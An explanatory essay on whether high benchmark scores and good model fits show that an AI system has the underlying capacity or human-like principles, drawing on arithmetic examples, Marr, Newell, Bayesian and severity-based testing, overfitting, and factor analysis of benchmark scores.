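# Benchmark coverage versus explanation: whether fitting many test results shows that a model captures the underlying capacity

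## Scores, capacities and the principles behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, theoretical physics, medical images and much else, and the best AI systems now do well on many of them. People usually want to know about a system's capacity, meaning the general ability that the test's designers hoped to measure, but a score is only indirect evidence of it.

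Suppose two pupils take a test of 100 multiplication problems using numbers from 1 to 99, and each gets 95 right. One uses the column method and makes a few carrying mistakes. The other has memorised a table of all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 and misremembers some entries. Their teacher cannot tell them apart by their marks alone. She then sets 417 × 638. The first pupil uses the same method and gets 266,046, while the second has no memorised entry for it.

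Coverage is the range of test results that a system matches, and the pupils have the same coverage on the original test. Principles are the rules or mechanisms by which a system produces its results. One pupil multiplies digits and carries, while the other recalls the answers. If a programmer writes a simulation of a pupil and adjusts its parameters until its answers match the pupil's on 80 of the problems, the result is a fitted model. The 20 problems that the programmer kept back for testing are held-out data. Success on held-out data rules out a model that has stored only the 80 answers, but not the memorised table, which also contains the other 20 products. Three-digit problems are out of distribution because they differ in kind from the problems used to fit the model.

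In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small neural networks to do schoolbook arithmetic on a grid of symbols, where the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves on. The training data were traces of an expert program, which for multiplication covered numbers of at most five digits. For binary arithmetic, they also built controllers that reproduce all the expert's traces up to the training length but stop too early on longer numbers. Even exhaustive data on short numbers therefore cannot distinguish the right procedure from the wrong one. For multiplication, the wrong procedure needs 38 internal states, compared with 32 for the expert, so it is not a huge lookup table.

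In practice, training mostly found the right procedure. Several networks multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without a wrong step. Papazov and colleagues attribute this to an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to assume certain kinds of pattern when it generalises from few data, but they do not yet know where this bias comes from. Longer tests would not have settled whether the networks were correct for numbers of every length. Papazov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and return an input length such that, if the two agree on all inputs up to that length, they must agree on all longer inputs too. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, handled random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples, but later checks found that it failed on numbers with long carries. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted explicit rules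 from their trained networks and proved that these rules carry out the schoolbook method on numbers of any length. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, for which they have experimental support.

Language models have shown a similar but less clear-cut pattern. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024), by the journalist Ananya, describes experiments by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on GPT-4 and its predecessors. The models multiplied one- and two-digit numbers perfectly but got hardly any four- and five-digit problems right. They reached some of their correct answers through incorrect intermediate steps. Those models are several generations old, but the finding about intermediate steps still shows that a right answer can be weak evidence of a right procedure.

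### Two questions about an AI system

Whether an AI system has an ability is a different question from whether it correctly models something else, such as the human mind or the motion of planets. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, similarly separates whether a machine processes information as people do from whether it is intelligent, and separates both questions from the engineering goal of building it.

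Answering yes to either question does not answer the other. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any child, but nobody takes it for a theory of how children multiply. A correct simulation of the memorising pupil must get 417 × 638 wrong, because the pupil does. A simulation that returned the right answer, 266,046, would be a worse model of the pupil even though it multiplied better. The dispute over Centaur, a language model fitted to 160 psychology experiments, is about whether it is a model of people, and its usefulness as a predictor does not settle that.

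### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, and psychologists have relied on the distinction ever since. Firestone summarises competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Because it is debatable whether a machine knows anything, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the terms more neutrally. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it.

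The machine counterpart of cheating is a shortcut, a pattern that yields right answers without the capacity in question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It relied on patterns in the questions, and the held-out questions shared those patterns, so testing on them did not rule out the shortcut. The researchers also ran four leading models on six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The models may still use the images when they have them, but they can get most of their score without them.

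An ablation removes part of an input to see what performance depends on, and the results vary considerably between tests. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. Without the images, it solved only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts, so a high score on this benchmark cannot come from the wording alone.

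The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave it zero. Across the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 supposed errors to the benchmark or the grader. On one of these benchmarks, PHYBench, the model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after correction.

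These scores may be too high, because the auditors of the three benchmarks examined only questions that the model had failed and dropped the defective ones. Flawed questions that it happened to answer "correctly" stayed in. The effect on PHYBench is too small to change the verdict, since the model still scores about 78% if all 13 excluded questions are counted as failures. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research-level problems in theoretical physics, similarly reports that several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked wrong until the experts who had written the problems found subtle errors in their own solutions.

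Besides faulty marking, unequal test conditions and interference from memorised answers can hide an ability. One study found that people beat language models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. They also cite work on networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can contain a general procedure and still do poorly on new problems because answers it memorised earlier interfere.

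Appeals to hidden competence could excuse any failure. Developmental psychologists therefore remove the plausible obstacles, test again, and give more weight to a failure that persists. Firestone gives two examples. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and because his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much stronger evidence of a real limit.

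### What is computed, how, and in what

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a machine is competent because its method is not human. In their view, a giant table of sums is not competence at addition because it doesn't help with new cases, but a general algorithm is, even if it looks strange to a person. This seems right for questions about ability, but when the question is whether the machine models a person, the difference between its method and a human one is what matters. It then helps to be precise about what "method" refers to.

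In *Vision*, David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing device, using a supermarket cash register as his first example. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition is the operation that fits the rules for a fair bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor their division into piles affects the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents numbers and which steps it follows. For instance, it might use Arabic numerals, add the last digits first and carry. The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A child who adds this way may be using the register's algorithm in entirely different hardware. Marr considered the levels only loosely connected, so an explanation at one level leaves many possibilities open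 at the others.

A claim about a system's principles is a claim at the algorithmic level, but benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the computational level, meaning which answers go with which questions. Sometimes that evidence is enough to distinguish two procedures. The column method and the table give different results outside the table, so one well-chosen problem can tell them apart. But some procedures always give the same answers. To find 17 × 638, the column pupil adds 7 × 638 = 4,466 to 10 × 638 = 6,380 and gets 10,846. Another pupil might halve 17 repeatedly and drop the remainders (17, 8, 4, 2, 1), double 638 alongside (638, 1,276, 2,552, 5,104, 10,208), and add the doubled numbers that stand next to odd ones: 638 + 10,208 = 10,846. The two methods agree for every pair of whole numbers, so a list of correct products cannot be used to tell which one a pupil uses.

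Both pupils can multiply, which is enough for someone who only cares about the ability. But a simulation that multiplies by halving and doubling is a wrong model of the pupil who multiplies in columns, even though it always gives the same product. We can only tell by looking at how long each problem takes, the mistakes, or the working itself. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to AI, placing the analysis of systematic errors at the algorithmic level and the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level.

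### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell's *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973) is a commentary on a set of symposium papers. Newell, who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie-Mellon University, admired the individual papers but despaired of them as a group. He listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had discovered, from the perception of chess positions to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 either-or questions that psychologists hoped to settle, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. Psychologists were implicitly planning to play twenty questions with nature, one experiment at a time. Newell saw no sign that anyone ever settled the questions, and he doubted that another 300 papers of the same quality would add up to a theory of the mind.

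Newell's explanation was that the same person can do the same task by radically different methods, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the set-up. As long as experimenters do not know the method, someone can always propose a new one that explains the old result. Newell concluded that experimenters should know which method their subject is using and never average over methods. One of his examples was David Klahr's work on subitizing, which is telling at a glance how many objects are in view. At one stage of the analysis, each extra object seemed to add 66 milliseconds to the response time. When Klahr looked at a single subject and left out the responses that involved eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. Averaging over the two pupils would mislead in the same way, because the result would describe a way of multiplying that neither uses.

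Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete simulations that perform the experimental task and include the control structure that determines which step comes next. They could also direct many studies at one complex task. His example was Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on how people work out problems like 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time an operation takes. He estimated them in separate small experiments instead of tuning them to the solution times that the model had to predict, which left him little room to force a fit. Finally, psychologists could write a single program for many tasks, perhaps including a standard intelligence test. Newell pursued this last remedy himself. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he presented his problem-solving architecture Soar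 as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until his death in 1992.

A large language model can fairly be described as a single program for many tasks, but wide coverage alone does not fulfil Newell's programme. Newell valued breadth because it would constrain a theory whose structure stayed fixed from task to task. He faulted even a well-known and quantitatively precise model of memory for needing a separate control scheme for each experiment. A network with billions of adjustable parameters has far more freedom than Soar or Dansereau's simulation, and it may match many human results by methods that no human uses. Its breadth is stronger evidence if researchers have used severe tests, which a claim would probably have failed if it were false, and crucial predictions, on which rival explanations disagree.

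## How much a good fit can prove

Many theories leave some numbers open, called free parameters, and researchers adjust these until the theory's output matches their data. They tend to count a close match in the theory's favour. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler (2000) call this a mistake. They argue that readers also need to know how much the theory rules out, how variable the data are, and whether the theory would have fitted other plausible results.

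Klahr's topic, telling at a glance how many objects are in view, illustrates all three. Suppose a theory predicts that response time rises in a straight line with the number of objects, but doesn't specify the slope. A slope of 25 milliseconds per object fits, but 66 or 200 would have fitted too, so the slope gives the theory no support. The theory does rule out a curve, but the data don't test that prediction if response times vary so much that a curve would fit them as well as a line. A vaguer theory might predict only that people never get faster as the number of objects grows. Precise measurements could confirm this, but nobody expected people to get faster, so the theory was unlikely to fail the test.

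*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster predicts rain in Turin on exactly three days next month. Another predicts that those days will be the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast is correct for 4,060 of them and the second for only one, so the second is much more impressive if it comes true.

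Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory that had been supported mainly by good fits and had later led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three from outside psychology, which included Kepler's work, were examples of good practice. It was clear what those theories ruled out, and so clear that the data might have contradicted them. A fitted model of human behaviour has to meet the same standard, because if researchers could have fitted it just as closely to the opposite results, its match with the real ones tells us little about people.

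### Shifting the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a result should change someone's mind. For two hypotheses, H1 and H2:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | H1) / P(result | H2)

Here P(result | H1) is the probability of the result if H1 is true. Statisticians call the fraction the Bayes factor.

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a new pupil multiplies in columns or has memorised the table of products up to 99 × 99. She sets 40 two-digit problems, and he gets them all right. Either kind of pupil has a 0.95 chance of getting each problem right, so the probability of 40 right answers is 0.95^40, or about 0.13, either way. The Bayes factor is 1, and her odds don't change. She then sets a three-digit problem. She gives a column pupil a 0.9 chance of solving it and a table pupil a 0.1 chance, since he may have some other way of working it out. A right answer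 multiplies the odds that he works in columns by nine. If she started at even odds, a right answer should make her 90% confident that he works in columns, and a wrong answer should make her 90% confident that he uses the table.

A large set of tests can still be useful if the hypotheses disagree only slightly about each one. If H1 gave each of the 40 right answers a probability of 0.95 and H2 gave each 0.90, the Bayes factor for all 40 would be (0.95/0.90)^40, or about 8.7, which is nearly as much evidence as the three-digit problem provides. But this assumes the results are independent under each hypothesis. A single shortcut may produce right answers to many questions, as it did on the chest X-ray benchmark that a text-only model could answer, so the later answers would add little evidence to the first few.

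The calculation also counts flexibility against a theory, provided that it uses the probability the theory gave the result before fitting. For example, in an experiment with ten possible outcomes, one theory might have a free parameter that can produce any of them. If nothing in the theory favours one setting over another, each outcome gets a probability of 0.1. A rival with no free parameters gives the fourth outcome a probability of 0.9. If the fourth outcome occurs, both theories can match it, but the odds shift ninefold towards the rival. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise says that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory might plausibly have failed. As van Dongen and colleagues summarise his view, the theory must both be precise and exclude outcomes that people had reason to expect.

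### Accommodation and overfitting

Accommodation means matching a result that researchers already knew when they built or fitted a model. Philosophers have long disputed whether it is weaker evidence than prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance and must be true. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

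A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports Whewell's side. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, lists them, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 are correct. The two lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person's prediction of the last toss much more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, so it is far more likely that the second person has a reliable method. On this view, prediction matters because it indicates a reliable method.

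Results that a theory was adjusted to fit can still be useful. The philosopher John Worrall's example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of any colour. Physicists can use the theory to calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands that appear when it passes through two slits. The bands support this value only if physicists have independent reason to believe the wave theory, and they are not by themselves evidence for the theory. Once physicists have the wavelength, the theory predicts what will happen with a single slit, and a correct prediction does support it. By the same reasoning, the data used to fit a network help researchers choose its parameters, but researchers need other results to show that the network is a good model.

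Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that predicting new data can support a theory more than fitting data already seen, because a theory built to fit known data may overfit. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern and tends to miss new points. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees the whole set before building hers. Someone who knows nothing else about the theories may have reason to prefer Penny's, because its success suggests that she did not overfit. When the two theories are the same, or when one can directly compare how well they balance fit against simplicity, it no longer matters which data each person saw before building her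 theory.

One way to make that comparison is the Akaike information criterion, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, and L is the probability the model assigns to the data at its best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better. Akaike showed that a fitted model's ln L overstates how well the model will do on new data from the same source, by about one unit per parameter on average. An extra parameter is therefore worth adding only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

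Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 55 heads. In successive runs of ten tosses, the numbers of heads are 7, 4, 5, 6, 5, 3, 8, 5, 6 and 6. Three models of the coin score as follows:

| Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | −69.3 | 138.6 |
| One unknown chance of heads, estimated at 0.55 | 1 | −68.8 | 139.6 |
| A separate chance of heads for each run of ten | 10 | −64.9 | 149.9 |

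The third model makes the data about 80 times more probable than the fair-coin model does, but it needs ten parameters and gets the worst score. It has mostly fitted chance variation. If the coin is fair, the model's estimate of 0.8 for the seventh run doesn't help predict future tosses.

Counting parameters works poorly for large neural networks. Under Akaike's criterion, a network with 70 billion parameters has a penalty of 140 billion points. Suppose researchers fit it to a million choices that people made between two options. Even a perfect fit would improve on random guessing by only about 1.4 million points, so the network could never get a good score, however well it predicted new choices. Akaike's derivation assumes that there are plenty of data for each parameter and that each parameter affects the predictions in its own way. Neither assumption holds here. For example, swapping two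 units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output.

A close fit is also an unreliable warning sign. *What is overfitting* (2021), a philosophical analysis of the concept, discusses the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's point that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalise well, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. What a network learns depends on its inductive bias as well as its size, as the arithmetic networks of Papazov and colleagues illustrate. For large networks, researchers therefore rely mainly on held-out data, which show directly how well a model does on new cases of the same kind.

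### Severe tests

Held-out data are only useful if researchers leave them alone. The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes a scandal at Duke University in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Over 100 patients signed up for trials that promised custom-made cancer treatment, in which a statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. The model's developers had tested it on separate data, but a student reported that they had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data properly apart, the model did no better than chance.

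If a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, the agreement is not evidence for the claim. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the hypothesis agree with the data and that it have a high probability of not passing the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test.

Some claims built from the data can still be severely tested by the same data. If a teacher calculates her class's average from the pupils' marks, her claim about the average is bound to fit the marks. But it could not have fitted them if it were false, so Mayo says that it has passed a maximally severe test.

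Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the data. In an example of Mayo's that van Dongen and colleagues discuss, a cooling system should discharge water at about 150°F, and water at 153°F or above would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The average of 100 measurements is 152°F, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150°F, the average would be below 152°F about 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is hotter than 150°F has passed a severe test. The claim that it is hotter than 153°F has a severity of only 0.16, because the average would be 152°F or lower 16% of the time if the true temperature were exactly 153°F. Similarly, a benchmark may be a severe test of the claim that a system answers a certain kind of question well, but a poor test of the claim that it does so in the way people do. Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition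 (ii)* reports this objection to neural networks as models of human vision.

Mayo argues that Bayes factors can strongly favour a claim that nobody has tested severely. For example, seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that 90% are white over the hypothesis that all are black is infinite. But the sighting hardly tests the 90% figure, since the Bayes factor over the hypothesis that 80% are white is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

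Van Dongen and colleagues use the same example to argue that severity only makes sense in comparison with particular alternatives. One white swan is enough to reject "all swans are black", but rejecting "fewer than 80% are white" takes a large sample. Both sides agree that one swan cannot establish the 90% figure, but disagree about whether a test must address every alternative or only the most plausible ones. In practice, much depends on whether anyone has thought of the right alternative. If a pupil gets 95 problems out of 100 right, a teacher who considers only guessing will correctly reject it but miss the memorised table.

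The two approaches differ more sharply over whether the way researchers found a result affects the evidence for it. One study that Mayo discusses looked for links between many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail-biting. If there are no real links and researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For Mayo, the search weakens the evidence for any link it finds. The Bayes factor for a particular link is the same whether researchers tested it alone or searched through many, although a Bayesian can start with low odds for a link that nobody had reason to expect.

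Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor does not depend on features of the procedure such as when researchers decide to stop collecting data. They instead consider severity when choosing an experiment. If a hypothesis makes specific, risky predictions, we can expect a test of it to shift the odds further. It seems sensible to follow Mayo at least in asking how many benchmarks or comparisons researchers tried before choosing which to report.

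A pupil with the memorised table would get all 40 two-digit multiplication problems right 13% of the time, and the probability is the same if the column hypothesis is true. Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos say that data agree with a hypothesis only if they are more probable when it is true than when it is false, so the 40 right answers fail the first part of the requirement. They fail it even though the column hypothesis would have done worse 87% of the time if it were false, which on its own would suggest a fairly severe test. The three-digit problem meets both parts, with a severity of 0.9 if the table is the only alternative.

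Severity is different from the probability that a claim is true. *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, points out that severity can be very low for both a claim and its denial. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but neither has passed a good test if nobody has run one. When a benchmark cannot distinguish a capacity from a shortcut, often neither the claim that an AI system has the capacity nor the claim that it lacks it has passed a good test.

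### Crucial experiments and background assumptions

Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests, and general relativity would have passed nearly all of them too. To decide between the theories, astronomers needed a case where the two predicted different results. Francis Bacon had described such cases in *Novum Organum* (1620), and Robert Hooke later coined the term "experimentum crucis", or crucial experiment, for them. General relativity predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the Newtonian figure. In 1919 Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending during a solar eclipse.

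Expeditions to Brazil and to the island of Principe each produced a result that supported Einstein. A third result, also from Brazil, appeared to refute him, but the astronomers rejected it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right because they had good evidence about the mirror. The philosopher Robert Hudson argues that there was legitimate reason to doubt their explanation.

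The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need further assumptions, for instance about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem also pointed out that eliminating one hypothesis does not prove its rival, because the truth may be something nobody has thought of.

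The same difficulty is more acute in psychology. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* uses the example that coffee makes people alert. To test this claim, a researcher must choose a way to measure alertness, and different measures could give different answers. If coffee appears to have no effect, the claim may be false or the measure may be bad. Benchmarks also depend on assumptions about the instructions, the reference answers and the grader. In the rope problem that GPT-5.6-Sol solved, the false assumption was about the grader.

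Doubts of this kind make a crucial test weaker, but not worthless. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that her marking of the three-digit problem is no better than a coin toss. The probability that she marks the answer as correct is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for a column pupil and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 for a table pupil. The Bayes factor falls from 9 to about 4.6. She can raise it again by checking her marking.

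Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who built on Karl Popper's work, accepted that scientists can protect a favoured theory by changing other assumptions. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a "hard core" of central claims and adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions. Lakatos counted these adjustments as progress if they led to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions proved correct.

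Astronomers made an adjustment of this kind when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They kept Newton's law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. An adjustment to the phlogiston theory was less successful. According to the theory, burning substances give off phlogiston, but some substances gain weight when they burn. The proposal that phlogiston has negative weight removed the contradiction, but it conflicted with everything else chemists knew about weight.

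Lakatos originally counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed, which seems too strict. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory when general relativity explained the discrepancy. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued that the discrepancy should still count as novel because Einstein had not used it to build his theory. Critics object that the strength of evidence should not depend on what a theorist had in mind. This objection has less force for a fitted model, because researchers with access to the training data can check whether it contained a given result. If it did, reproducing that result is not a novel prediction, whatever the developers intended.

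Even novel predictions do not guarantee that a theory has the right principles. Some philosophers credit Ptolemy's astronomy with successful novel predictions, although it put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions.

### The case for prediction

Explanations can also be wrong, and researchers who care only about explanation may not notice. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman criticised colleagues who assume a simple model of how nature produced their data, check that it fits, and then interpret its parameters as facts about nature. If the model imitates nature poorly, the interpretation may be wrong. Breiman preferred to treat the mechanism as unknown and judge algorithms by their accuracy on new data.

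Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that their field's focus on the causes of behaviour has produced intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict what people will do. They also warn that the human mind may be too complex for any model that people can understand to describe it well. If so, psychologists may have to choose between a complex model that predicts accurately and a simpler one that makes sense to them.

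These arguments help correct the idea that prediction is only an engineering goal. Accuracy on held-out data is often a severe test of whether a model has found patterns that extend to new cases of the same kind. It can also reveal gaps in a theory. If a network predicts people's choices much better than the leading theory does, the theory has missed some regularity in those choices, even if nobody yet knows how the network makes its predictions.

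The model that predicts best need not be the closest to the truth, as the statistician Galit Shmueli explained in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.52. An estimate from 100 tosses will typically be off by about 0.05, while the assumption that the coin is fair will be off by only 0.02, so the false assumption will predict future tosses better on average. With 10,000 tosses, the estimate's typical error falls to 0.005, and the estimate then predicts better.

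Different models can also predict almost equally well. Breiman gave the example of a regression that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of five variables chosen from 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and several may be nearly tied for accuracy while giving quite different accounts of which variables matter. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against using the most accurate model as an explanation without considering the trade-offs between prediction and explanation. Researchers often make predictive models deliberately unrealistic to prevent overfitting, and other predictive models are too complex to interpret.

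"Prediction" can also mean two things, as a reader commenting on LessWrong's *Choosing prediction over explanation in psychology* points out. It can mean predicting Y after observing X, written P(Y | X = x), or predicting Y after intervening to set X, written P(Y | do(X = x)). A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. A model trained on barometer readings and weather records could pass every held-out test drawn from the same records and still be wrong about what happens when someone moves the needle. Someone who claims that a model works by the same principles as people also needs the second kind of prediction, because the model and people should then respond the same way when an experimenter changes the conditions.

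## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

An AI system that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

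Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because the benchmarks all measure a single general ability, or for other reasons. If there is a single ability, we could use a few scores to predict a lot about how a system will do on untested tasks. But we cannot determine which explanation is right from the usual statistical summaries.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table of models and benchmarks, like this invented one:

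| Model | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, so researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardised scores. In this table, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7.

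Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first component. Here the three weights are equal, at about 0.58, and the first component has a variance of 2.4. The three columns have a total variance of 3, so the first component's share of the variance is 2.4/3, or 80%. Two further components, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, account for 10% each. In general, if k benchmarks all correlate at r:

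share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The 80% share describes how the models in the table differ from one another. It doesn't mean that 80% of any model's ability is general. The first component also leaves out some differences between the models. Models A, B and C get exactly the same value on it, although A is the best of the three at science, B at coding and C at maths.

Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but proposes an explanation for them:

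score on a benchmark = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark

If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.84 reproduce the correlations of 0.7, and the factor then accounts for 0.84², or about 70%, of each benchmark's variance. PCA gives 80% because it has no separate term for variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of an odd answer format, so some of that variation ends up in the first component.

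The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this approach in 1904. He noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence, which he called g, was the cause. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the same approach with language models in place of people and tasks in place of test items. The analogy is only mathematical and does not assume that the models think like people.

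### How strong the general factor is

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it roughly measures how well a model does across all the benchmarks.

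The second component is barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model acts over many steps, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025.

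Other studies have found larger shares. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75%. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six domains. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different methods and ranges of models. Epoch also filled gaps in its table with estimates from similar cases.

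Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all correlate because all three increase with age. Newer AI models are likewise better at almost everything. Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over release dates from each benchmark and analysed what was left. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score above the trend for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

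Krakauer also compared models released close together. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from the year to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to growing specialisation, but with so few models, much of it may be due to which ones were in the sample.

He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and coding, because most benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the first component. This inference is doubtful because removing the component can itself produce negative correlations. When the weights are nearly equal, as they are here, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If all five benchmarks correlate equally, removing the first component leaves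 every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever the models' abilities, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53.

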